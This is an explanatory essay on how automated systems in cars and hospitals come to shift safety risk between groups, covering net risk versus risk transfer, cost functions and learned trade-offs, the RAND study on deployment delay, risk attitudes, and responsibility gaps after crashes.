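# Automated decisions about who bears safety risks: overall gains, accountability, predictability and legitimacy

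## What a safety-critical risk trade-off is and how a machine comes to make one

A risk trade-off is a choice in which lowering one risk, or one person's risk, raises another. A surgeon who gives a donated liver to one patient leaves somebody else on the waiting list, and a driver who pulls away from one vehicle gets closer to whatever is on the other side. Until recently, people made all such choices, either by writing rules in advance or by using their judgement at the moment. Computer systems now make some of them in cars and hospitals, and many of these systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether computer systems should make these choices.

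In the driving case, a car is on a street where traffic keeps to the left. A lorry draws level on its right while a cyclist rides near the kerb on its left. The car moves half a metre to the left, which makes a collision with the lorry less likely and a collision with the cyclist more likely. This trip will almost certainly end without a crash. But if a manufacturer puts the same behaviour into every car it sells, over enough miles those cars will hit slightly fewer lorries and slightly more cyclists.

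*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a lane-positioning method, already patented by Google, for a car with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. Moving towards the small car presumably makes crashes less severe overall, but it also "transfers risk from one party to another, without anyone's consent". *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (New America, 2018) points out that lane position is a safety-critical decision, meaning one whose errors can kill or seriously injure people. A reasonable person could defend favouring the truck, favouring the smaller road user or keeping to the centre.

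Keeping a self-driving car midway between two other road users is also a choice about who bears risk. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, had 1,807 people in Germany position a self-driving car between two other road users on a screen. The middle position gave the lowest chance of any collision, and participants knew that every collision would kill everyone involved. On average, they still moved the car away from the vehicle with more people inside, and by about as much when they imagined themselves in the self-driving car.

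### Risk, net risk and who bears it

In safety engineering, risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the severity of the harm. Goodall gives the example of a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which comes to one expected death. Safety standards differ in what they count as harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the main standards for cars. ISO 26262 covers injury to people from a malfunction, while UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, also covers damage to property, animals and the environment.

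Net risk is the sum of the risks to everyone affected. Risk transfer is an increase in some people's risk that accompanies a decrease in others', whatever happens to net risk. Suppose a city has a million car occupants and 100,000 cyclists, and neither number changes. After the city changes its policy on automated cars, yearly deaths among car occupants drop from 10 to 4, but deaths among cyclists rise from 10 to 12. Total road deaths fall from 20 to 16, so net risk falls even though risk is transferred to cyclists.

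| | People | Deaths before | Deaths after | Per million before | Per million after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 1,000,000 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Cyclists | 100,000 | 10 | 12 | 100 | 120 |
| Together | 1,100,000 | 20 | 16 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

The invented policy reduces net risk, since four fewer people die each year. It also transfers risk, because the cyclists' risk rises by a fifth while the occupants' falls by 60%. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes a similar case from Goodall, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thought the public might not accept this, although it saves 900 lives. According to Koopman and Widen, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), by an expert group that advised the European Commission,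 recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. The invented policy does not meet this recommendation because it puts cyclists at greater risk.

Nobody can tell from death counts alone whether risk has moved from one group to another, because the counts don't show the risk to each person. Before the change, each cyclist ran ten times the risk of each car occupant, even though the two groups had the same number of deaths. Afterwards the ratio is thirty to one. Even a person who both drives and cycles, at the ordinary risk for each, ends up worse off, because driving has become safer by 6 in a million and cycling more dangerous by 20 in a million. If the number of cyclists had grown to 150,000 over the same period, 12 deaths would mean 80 per million, and cycling would have become safer per person even though more cyclists died.

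The best-known official standard, positive risk balance, requires an automated system to cause less total harm than the human practice it replaces. The phrase comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the German transport minister, which held that governments should not license such systems without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Such a standard is stricter if the system is compared with careful drivers rather than average ones. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that under the UN and EU approval rules, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level exceeds that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Suppose that in the invented city average drivers cause 20 deaths a year and careful ones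 would cause 15. A system that causes 16 would then meet the German standard but not the UN and EU one.

As worded, both tests compare overall levels of risk, so a transfer of risk to cyclists could pass either. But the German commission's other rules call for as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who have no vehicle body to protect them. The rules also forbid offsetting one victim against another in an unavoidable crash, though the commission concedes that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

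### Who settles the trade-off, and when

Sometimes a public rule settles the trade-off. A speed limit through a village sets how much danger pedestrians bear so that drivers can arrive sooner, and an organ allocation policy sets which patients wait. Officials sometimes put explicit values on both safety and time. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of saved travel time at $13.30 (cited by Goodall), which makes one prevented death equivalent to about 707,000 hours of saved travel. Regulators also differ in when they intervene. *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* (Cooper, Levy and De Sa, 2021) contrasts the US drug regulator, which typically requires several phases of trials before a medicine can be sold, with the US road safety regulator, whose strongest power is to recall faulty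 cars afterwards. Waiting for evidence protects people from bad products but delays good ones, so the choice of when to intervene is also a trade-off between risks.

At other times a person settles the trade-off on the spot. A surgeon judges whether a frail patient can wait another month. A driver swerves to avoid a jaywalker, accepting a little danger to protect someone to whom, as Goodall notes, the driver owed no legal duty. Such judgements respond to details that no rule covers, and they vary from one person to the next. They are also made quickly, and people tend to forgive a mistake made in panic. Software makers, by contrast, fix the response beforehand, sometimes years before the crash.

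Trade-offs can also come from a system's design. Many systems choose by minimising a cost function, a formula that scores how bad each possible outcome would be, and the weights in the formula fix how one person's risk counts against another's. Goodall reproduces an example from another Google patent, in which a car is stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light and could edge into the next lane to see better. The example scores hitting a pedestrian at 100,000, a crash with an oncoming vehicle at 20,000, and losing the current camera view at 10. The computer multiplies each score by the outcome's probability and compares the results. The numbers are only illustrative, but an engineer who changed 100,000 to 10,000 would have decided that pedestrians should bear more danger so that the car could get a better view of a traffic light.

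A threshold also shifts risk from one person to another, though less visibly. A car might estimate a 70% chance, or a 7% chance, that a pedestrian will step off the pavement, and somebody has to choose the probability at which it brakes. If that threshold is low, the car will often brake for nothing, which endangers the driver behind; Koopman and Widen note that people commonly blame this "phantom braking" for rear-end crashes into automated vehicles. Raising the threshold moves the danger to the pedestrian. Computing time matters too, since a car that waits for a more accurate reading reacts later. As Cooper and colleagues stress, designers can tune this balance, though they may think of it as a performance setting.

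### How a trade-off can arise that nobody stated

When engineers write a cost function by hand, its weights are there to read. Goodall counts this as an advantage over machine learning, because after a crash investigators could trace the calculation and see why the car did what it did. A learning system gets its behaviour from fitting to data. Such systems range from regression scores, weighted sums whose weights a statistician estimates from past cases, to neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. In each case the designers pick an objective, typically a measure of how badly the system does on recorded examples, and a computer adjusts the weights to make that measure as small as it can. Nobody has to specify how much a cyclist counts relative to a lorry, but the system will still weigh them in some ratio, which follows from the objective and the data.

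The simplest way for a machine to come to make such a trade-off is to imitate people. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), a Google patent, describes a table of distances to keep from different objects, which may be based on "observations of human-like driving behavior". It gives cyclists and pedestrians extra room because collisions with them are more severe, and it also gives large trucks extra room. When there isn't enough room for both, the computer ranks them, overrides one of the two limits or splits the difference. A network trained to copy recorded drivers could replace the table. If those drivers edged towards the kerb whenever a truck came alongside, the network will too. A nervous habit shared by thousands of people then becomes the policy of a fleet without anyone at the company having discussed it.

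A system can also come to make a trade-off because some situations are rare in its training data. In an invented example, 990 of 1,000 training scenes involve only cars and 10 involve a cyclist, and the system starts with an average error of 0.10 on both. An adjustment cuts the error on car scenes to 0.09 but raises the error on cyclist scenes fivefold, to 0.50. The fitting procedure tracks only the average over all scenes, which falls from 0.10 to about 0.094, so it keeps the adjustment. Designers can correct for this by giving cyclist scenes more weight, but then they must choose how much, which makes the trade-off explicit.

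An objective can also leave people out. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that most published methods for planning a car's path either compute risk from the automated vehicle's own perspective or assume that risk is the same from everyone's perspective. The risk clearly differs between a car and a bicycle. In the street scene above, a planner that minimised only the danger to its own passengers would move away from the lorry and towards the cyclist, because a cyclist can do a car's passengers very little harm. This can happen without any learning, since a hand-written formula can also omit the risk to other people. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) states that path planning always distributes risk among road users, "at least implicitly".

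Testers can still uncover a trade-off that nobody has stated. They can run the finished system through thousands of simulated streets, measure how much room it leaves on each side, and calculate the ratio from the results. But they have to think to check, and somebody then has to say what the ratio should have been.

### Advising and deciding

How much these trade-offs matter depends on how the system's output is used. A system advises when a person makes the choice and is free to ignore the output, and it decides when the output takes effect unless somebody steps in. For example, a blind-spot warning light advises the driver, while a car that steers itself decides. A score that ranks patients for a liver transplant advises if the surgeon may pick another patient, but decides if the liver is automatically offered to the patient ranked first.

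The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted it to be clear in every vehicle whether the system is driverless or a driver "retains accountability with the option of overruling". That distinction is easy to make on paper, but a driver who has half a second to object, or who stopped paying attention ten minutes ago, has no practical chance to overrule the system. Koopman and Widen describe an investigation into a driving automation system that users were supposed to supervise. It was involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death, and part of the problem was that the system did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. Whether a person has the time, the information and a real inclination to overrule the system is a better test than whether they have the formal right to do so.

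### What would count as an overall gain

The main argument for letting systems decide is that fewer people would get hurt. For this to be true, the net risk to everyone affected must be lower than under the practice the system replaces, when the two are compared under similar conditions.

Human and automated drivers are hard to compare under like conditions. In Pennsylvania the death rate per mile differs about fivefold between the safest type of road and the most dangerous, according to Koopman and Widen, so a fleet that keeps to safer roads will look safe whether people or machines drive it. They also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which a new automated car may be safer than the average car on the road only because it has automatic emergency braking, while the automated driver is worse than a human driving the same vehicle.

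Counting everyone at risk means looking beyond crash reports. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. Koopman and Widen say that no one definitively showed that these incidents harmed anyone, but a patient waiting for a delayed ambulance should count as much as a passenger.

A system could pass this test and still face three objections, which concern accountability, predictability and legitimacy. When its trade-off kills someone, there may be no person who can properly answer for the death. A system fitted to past cases may also behave in new ones in ways that neither its makers nor the people at risk could foresee. And even a system that always chose well would be imposing danger on people who never gave anyone the right to impose it.

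## The case for letting learning systems set the trade-off

The case for delegation rests on a comparison. People get these decisions wrong too, so it isn't enough to point out that a machine will sometimes make a fatal mistake. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), the American lawyers Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that officials should judge a computer system against the people it would replace. Human decision-making, they write, is already hard to inspect, prone to bias and too often unaccountable, and a machine needs only to improve on it. Their subject is government agencies, but supporters of automated driving reason in much the same way. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

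1. People already make these risk trade-offs, and will go on making them if machines don't.
2. They make them inconsistently and often misjudge the risks.
3. A system that learns from enough data can estimate the risks more accurately and apply one standard to every case.
4. If such a system sets the trade-off, fewer people will die or suffer serious injury.
5. When one way of deciding harms fewer people than another, society should use it unless there is a stronger reason not to.
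6. Refusing to delegate therefore costs lives, and whoever refuses has to justify the loss.

Supporters of letting learning systems set the trade-off make four arguments, about accuracy, consistency, explicitness and delay. One argument can hold when another fails, since a system can treat similar cases consistently and still be wrong about all of them.

### Accuracy

Researchers have often compared clinicians' judgements with those of statistical formulas. In the median study, the formulas were right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%, according to Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who favours wider use of algorithms, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025). Over 100,000 cases, that would mean 5,000 more correct judgements. But Sunstein warns that such totals look impressive because the populations are so large, and that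 "a slight increase in accuracy remains slight".

Being right more often doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a dangerous illness. Doctors miss 100 of them and send 3,100 healthy people for needless tests, so they are wrong in 32% of cases. A formula misses 200 and sends 2,500 healthy people for tests, so it is wrong in 27%. The formula is more accurate, but it misses twice as many sick patients. To say which is safer, somebody has to decide how many needless tests are worth doing to catch one more illness.

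The best case for delegation is that better prediction can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes research on New York judges, who decide which defendants to jail before trial. Jailing fewer people normally means accepting more crime. But an algorithm told high-risk defendants from low-risk ones better than the judges did, so the city could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

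The case also depends on conditions that many decisions don't meet. Coglianese and Lai say an agency must be able to state its goal precisely and have relevant, up-to-date data, and that it should then check that the system improves on current practice.

### Consistency between like cases

Two surgeons may judge the same patient differently, and so may one surgeon on different days. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, calls judgements that vary in this unwanted way "noisy". He argues that algorithms eliminate noise, which prevents unequal treatment and reduces errors. When lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, he thinks the moral case for it "starts to look really strong".

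The point about unequal treatment is easy to accept, because nobody's chance of a transplant should depend on which surgeon is on duty. The point about errors holds only if the system's bias, its consistent error in one direction, is small enough.

Statisticians often measure error as the average of the squared errors, which equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the noise. Suppose a patient's true risk of dying within a year is 20%. If half the doctors estimate 10% and half estimate 30%, they have no bias because their average is correct, but each is off by 10 percentage points, so their average squared error is 100. A system that always estimates 25% has a squared error of only 25. One that always estimates 35% has a squared error of 225, more than the doctors', and it repeats the same mistake for every similar patient.

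A system's consistency is also limited to the facts it has. Two patients with identical records may look different to a surgeon who has examined both.

### Explicitness

People can criticise the weights in a hand-written cost function before anybody gets hurt, whereas a driver who swerves can't say even afterwards how much weight she gave to a cyclist's safety. Goodall describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car programmed only to maximise safety would always hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would think this unfair to the more careful rider, and the designers could respond by leaving helmets out of the calculation.

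Designers can also compare cost functions before choosing one. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, researchers wrote three for a simulated car. The egoistic cost, J_e, counts only the risk to the car itself, the altruistic cost, J_a, counts only the risk to other road users, and the collective cost is their average:

J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

They ran each version through 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective one took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic car did worst overall because it put so much risk on itself. These figures are the software's own estimates of risk, and the other simulated vehicles never reacted to the car, so they don't show what would happen on real roads. But they give a regulator or a cyclists' association specific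 figures to debate. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) makes a similar point about the balance between speed and accuracy in a car's computing, calling it "a design decision point with which stakeholders can engage".

The argument is weaker for learning systems. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that people have to run an algorithm, not just read its code, to find out what it will do. They still think it is easier to examine than a person. An investigator can ask what outcome the developers chose for the system to predict and which data they gave it, then change one fact about a case and run it again. With a transplant score, for example, she could change a patient's age from 30 to 60, leave everything else the same and see how far the patient drops in the ranking, which is a test she couldn't run on a surgeon.

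However, this works only if developers keep the training data and the other components and let investigators examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this and warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

### The cost of delay

If automated cars would save lives, keeping them off the road while people debate their ethics would lead to more deaths. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls this "perhaps the strongest argument" against research on the subject.

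The best-known attempt to measure the harm from delaying automated cars is *The Enemy of Good*, published in 2017 by RAND, an American research organisation. In it, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared letting companies sell the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with making companies wait until the cars were 75% or 90% safer.

Waiting to introduce automated cars could matter a great deal, because most of their benefit comes long after the first sale and a late start delays all of it. In a simplified calculation, the number of lives saved in a year is roughly the number of deaths there would otherwise be, multiplied by the share of miles that automated cars drive and by how much safer they are. With 40,000 deaths a year, cars that drive 10% of miles and are 10% safer save 400 lives, while cars that drive 80% of miles and are 90% safer save 28,800.

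RAND's model estimates road deaths year by year from assumptions its users supply, including how much people will travel, how quickly automated cars will spread, how safe those cars will be at first and later, and whether ordinary cars will also get safer. The researchers tried 500 combinations of assumptions. Introducing automated cars early saved more lives than waiting in most of these scenarios over the short term, and in all of them over the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios for the United States.

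| | Sales begin in 2020 | Sales begin in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. The later cars become nearly perfect only five years after the earlier ones, so much of the gap must come from how slowly drivers replace their cars. The result also assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on public roads. If companies could make cars nearly perfect quickly without selling them widely, the two policies might lead to similar numbers of deaths, but Kalra and Groves thought this implausible.

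The figures follow from assumptions and predate any large deployment. Kalra and Groves (2017) say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. There was also no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached the 10% mark. Kalra worried that one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the right standard was probably "somewhere in between" slightly better and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, and said this had not influenced the work.

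Even if the estimates were right, they would support selling the cars early, but not necessarily letting learning systems set the trade-off. A government could decide for itself how to weigh risks to cyclists against risks to passengers and still allow the cars on the road in the same year. The harm from delay is a reason against human control of the trade-off only if human control takes longer.

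### Whose attitude to risk

Two systems can assign the same probabilities and still choose differently, because a risk-neutral system considers only the average expected harm, while a risk-averse one gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, argues that a system's attitude to risk must therefore match that of the person it decides for. She says that people can check facts, but there is no "right" risk attitude.

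Suppose an empty delivery van is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road while a car with four people in it approaches. The van can pass close to the cyclist or move out towards the car. The risk-neutral version multiplies the number of deaths in each possible crash by the probability of that crash, and the risk-averse version squares the number of deaths first.

| | Chance of a fatal crash | Deaths if it happens | Risk-neutral score | Risk-averse score |
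|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 10 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Move out towards the car | 2 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 |

Lower scores are better, so the risk-neutral van moves out and the risk-averse van passes close to the cyclist. In Paté-Cornell's notation, the vans differ in their risk aversion, −U″(x)/U′(x), where U(x) is the value the system gives to outcome x. If x is minus the number of deaths, the neutral van uses U = x, which gives a risk aversion of zero, and the averse van uses U = −x², which gives a positive one.

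Over 100,000 such encounters, the neutral policy would lead to about 80 deaths and the averse policy to about 100. A regulator responsible for the whole fleet has good reason to prefer the neutral policy, though someone thinking about a single encounter might reasonably dread the crash that kills four.

Paté-Cornell's condition is easiest to apply when the person making the choice also bears the risk. She describes an AI system that recommended a surgical test for a patient with an unclear mammogram and a negative biopsy. The patient was less risk-averse than the system and knew more about her own and her family's medical history. The dangers of surgery and of a missed cancer were both hers to weigh, and she declined the test after getting a second opinion. She was still free of cancer 25 years later, though that doesn't prove she chose well.

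People at risk on a road may disagree about how much risk to accept. Paté-Cornell imagines a knob that would let a passenger set the car's risk aversion, and notes that it might raise liability problems. A cyclist outside the car would have no control over that setting. A system that decides for people with different attitudes to risk can't match all of them, so somebody has to choose whose attitude counts.

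Existing practice doesn't always meet the condition either. Health economists often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, which are extra years of life adjusted for health. Thoma (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, points out that this method respects people's own valuations of states of health but imposes risk neutrality on them, and she finds no good justification for treating the two differently.

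A learning system may also develop a risk preference that nobody chose. Haupt and Narayanan (2024), in *Risk preferences of learning algorithms*, studied epsilon-Greedy, a common method that usually picks the option with the best record so far and occasionally tries one at random. When options had the same average payoff, it almost always ended up choosing the one whose payoff varied less, under a wide range of conditions. Designers who specify a risk-neutral system therefore also have to test whether the system they get is risk-neutral.

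### Deciding, advising and auditing

The case has a strong version, in which the system decides, and a weak version, in which it advises a person or audits decisions people have already made. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the two main lines of reasoning the "Awful Human Argument", that machines decide better than people, and the "Better Together Argument", that machines can improve human decisions. They consider both far too optimistic for decisions about people.

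The weak version needs less evidence, because a system that is worse than a doctor overall can still catch some of the doctor's mistakes, though the doctor must be able to tell when to trust it. An audit is even easier to justify, because it gives the model no say in how the next patient is treated. A hospital could run a model over last year's decisions to find similar patients whom its surgeons treated differently. But neither advice nor an audit can help a driver who has a fraction of a second to brake, so the largest promised gains on the road depend on the strong version.

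### Which premises evidence can settle

The first four premises are empirical. Studies can test how consistently people decide and how accurately a system estimates risk, and crash or transplant records can show whether deaths fall once the system is in use. The results may differ between roads and hospitals, and good estimates in one don't show that a system will work in the other.

The fifth premise is moral, and so is part of the fourth, because adding up harms requires deciding how much weight to give serious injuries relative to deaths. Someone who believes that no group should face more danger to reduce total harm can accept every figure and still reject the conclusion. With good records, the invented city could confirm that its policy had put cyclists in more danger, but it would still have to decide whether to accept that.

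## The objection from accountability

Even if automated cars cut road deaths, they will still hit some people, and those people or their families will want to know who answers for it. When a human driver hits a cyclist, she can ask him why he moved over, and a court can make him reply. A learning system can't answer for what it did, and the people who built it may say, sometimes truthfully, that they didn't know what it would do on that street and couldn't have stopped it. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine has caused harm and no person is properly responsible for it.

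### Matthias's dilemma

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over control from the manufacturer.
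3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, in response to surroundings its makers never saw.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
5. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and nobody else has more control than they do.
6. Society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

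Matthias thinks that giving them up is unrealistic, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

The second step also applies to everyday objects. The owner is responsible if a candle burns a house down during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, to show how learning breaks this pattern. The robot adjusts its own walk, learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The child's parents only switched it on, and Sony never programmed it to gallop.

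Some accidents already happen without anyone being held responsible. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He says people don't blame her, and society shares the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

The argument is weakest at the third and fourth steps. Matthias relies heavily on machines that keep learning after their release, but a company can also train a system, freeze it and test it before anyone uses it. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, saying that even if a manufacturer knew that 97% of its lifts ran within 1% of their best performance, this would neither guarantee against errors nor help decide who is responsible. That seems right about one late lift, but it is less convincing about a risk trade-off, which concerns how often different people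 get hurt.

Matthias describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose developers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. He concludes that nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if users knew the system's limits. That may be right, but the programmer still chose which kind of error patients would face and could explain that choice to any of them.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can't control a system that learns from experience, the commanding officer didn't choose the target, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to answer for what they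 do. A just war requires that someone can answer for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. The head of a robotaxi company could make the same promise. The public would then know whom to blame, but she would have no more control over each car than before. Sparrow objects to blaming the officer because of this same lack of control.

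Sparrow's argument has a limit that matters for cars. He concedes that a merely unpredictable weapon resembles long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order to fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. A robotaxi that sometimes misjudges a gap is surely closer to artillery than to a robot with purposes of its own.

### Five gaps after one collision

"Responsibility" covers several things, and after a crash one can be missing while the others are present. Bonnefon and colleagues distinguish five such gaps, which are easiest to compare in a single case.

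Suppose the planner in a company's driverless taxis has learned from human drivers to move half a metre towards a cyclist whenever a lorry draws level on the other side. Compared with staying in the middle, this lowers collisions with lorries from 6 to 3 per million encounters and raises collisions with cyclists from 1 to 2. The fleet has 10 million such encounters a year, so each year it hits 30 fewer lorries and 10 more cyclists. One of the taxis hits a cyclist and breaks her hip.

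| Gap | What it would mean here | Does insurance close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Nobody has to pay for her treatment and lost wages | Yes, if it pays without a long dispute over fault |
| Accountability | Nobody can explain to her why the taxi moved towards her | No |
| Culpability | Nobody can fairly take the blame | No |
| Obligation | Before the crash, nobody had a clear duty to check how much room cyclists got | No, though premiums may encourage some checks |
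| Virtue | People at the company lacked the skill, courage or motivation to deal with the problem | No |

Liability, accountability and culpability concern what happens after the crash, while obligation and virtue concern what people should have done before it. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) calls the liability gap a "compensation gap", which is a plainer name.

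The accountability gap arises partly because so many people contribute to a car's behaviour. One firm builds the vehicle, another writes the software, a third supplies the learning component, thousands of drivers provide the data and a public agency sets the standards. Bonnefon and colleagues ask that somebody be able to explain the car's behaviour by pointing to the choices of at least one person who designed, controlled or used the system, not that every movement be traced to one person's action. In this case a truthful explanation might be that the engineers had the car copy drivers who were afraid of lorries and never checked how this affected cyclists.

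The company can explain its policy to the injured woman, but it may not be able to explain her accident. The fleet hits about 20 cyclists a year in such encounters, and about half of those collisions result from the move towards the kerb. Nobody can tell her whether hers is one of them.

Explaining the collision is not enough to establish culpability, which requires that someone made a mistake without a good excuse. The company would be hard to excuse if it had never tested the planner near cyclists, but there might be a genuine culpability gap if it had tested carefully and still missed the pattern. A competent team with a simulator could have predicted about 20 collisions like this one, although Matthias would be right that nobody could have predicted this particular one. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn against the opposite error of scapegoating someone, such as a developer blamed for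 her employer's decision.

The obligation and virtue gaps arise long before the crash. An engineer may notice that the taxis drift towards the kerb but assume that checking this is the supplier's job, which is an obligation gap. Or she may know that it is her job but keep quiet because she fears being sacked, which is a virtue gap. Bonnefon and colleagues want companies to reward people who speak up, since laws alone won't create that habit.

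Insurance pays the cyclist's bills, but it doesn't require anyone to tell her why the taxi moved or to fix the planner. Premiums can encourage a company to improve safety, but they depend on the cost of claims. If a collision with a lorry costs the insurer £20,000 and a collision with a cyclist £50,000, the move towards the kerb saves £600,000 in lorry claims and adds £500,000 in cyclist claims. The insurer saves £100,000 overall, while ten more people get hurt. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore insist that insurance should never encourage anyone to avoid their duties to prevent harm, explain it and accept blame for avoidable mistakes.

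### Blaming the nearest human

Someone may still be blamed when there is a responsibility gap. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame often falls on the person closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

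One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot stopped working, and pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automatic systems suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part.

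Elish sees the same pattern in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were off while that software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. When Elish wrote, the driver faced a possible manslaughter charge.

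Elish doesn't claim that these people did nothing wrong, or that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, for example, the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the fault before the story became public. Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely after a dramatic accident, when reporters need an explanation quickly and an operator seems to have had a chance to act. A few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens, but they show that putting a person beside a machine doesn't ensure that the right person is held accountable.

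Taking the driver out of the car doesn't solve the problem, because the blame may then fall on the nearest person outside it. Elish suggests that people who drove into the back of Google's test cars may have taken the blame for crashes that the cars' unusual caution helped cause. In the taxi case, the company might blame the cyclist for riding too far from the kerb.

### Tracing responsibility, or denying the gap

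Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the responsibility gap as new and impossible to close. Large organisations had the same problem long before learning machines, since a bureaucracy can do harm through hundreds of small decisions, none of them clearly wrong. AI makes the problem worse because its behaviour is harder to foresee and explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish a government's duty to explain its decisions to the public from people's ordinary duty to explain themselves to one another, as when a patient asks a doctor about a diagnosis that came from software the doctor doesn't understand.

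Their remedy is "meaningful human control", in which designers arrange people, organisations and machines into a system that responds to the right human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it. They doubt that more explainable software or new liability laws would be enough on their own. For the taxi company, meaningful control might mean naming one manager who approves how the planner divides the road, and giving her the test results for cyclists and the power to stop a release.

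According to Danaher, the philosopher Sven Nyholm also traces responsibility back to people. A supervisor can be responsible for what her staff do without controlling their every movement, and Nyholm thinks the same is true of people who supervise and direct machines. The comparison fits a robotaxi company well, because the company decides where its taxis operate, monitors how they perform and can take them off the road. The comparison is more useful for identifying who should explain a crash than who deserves blame, because many people may each have played a small part in the company's decision.

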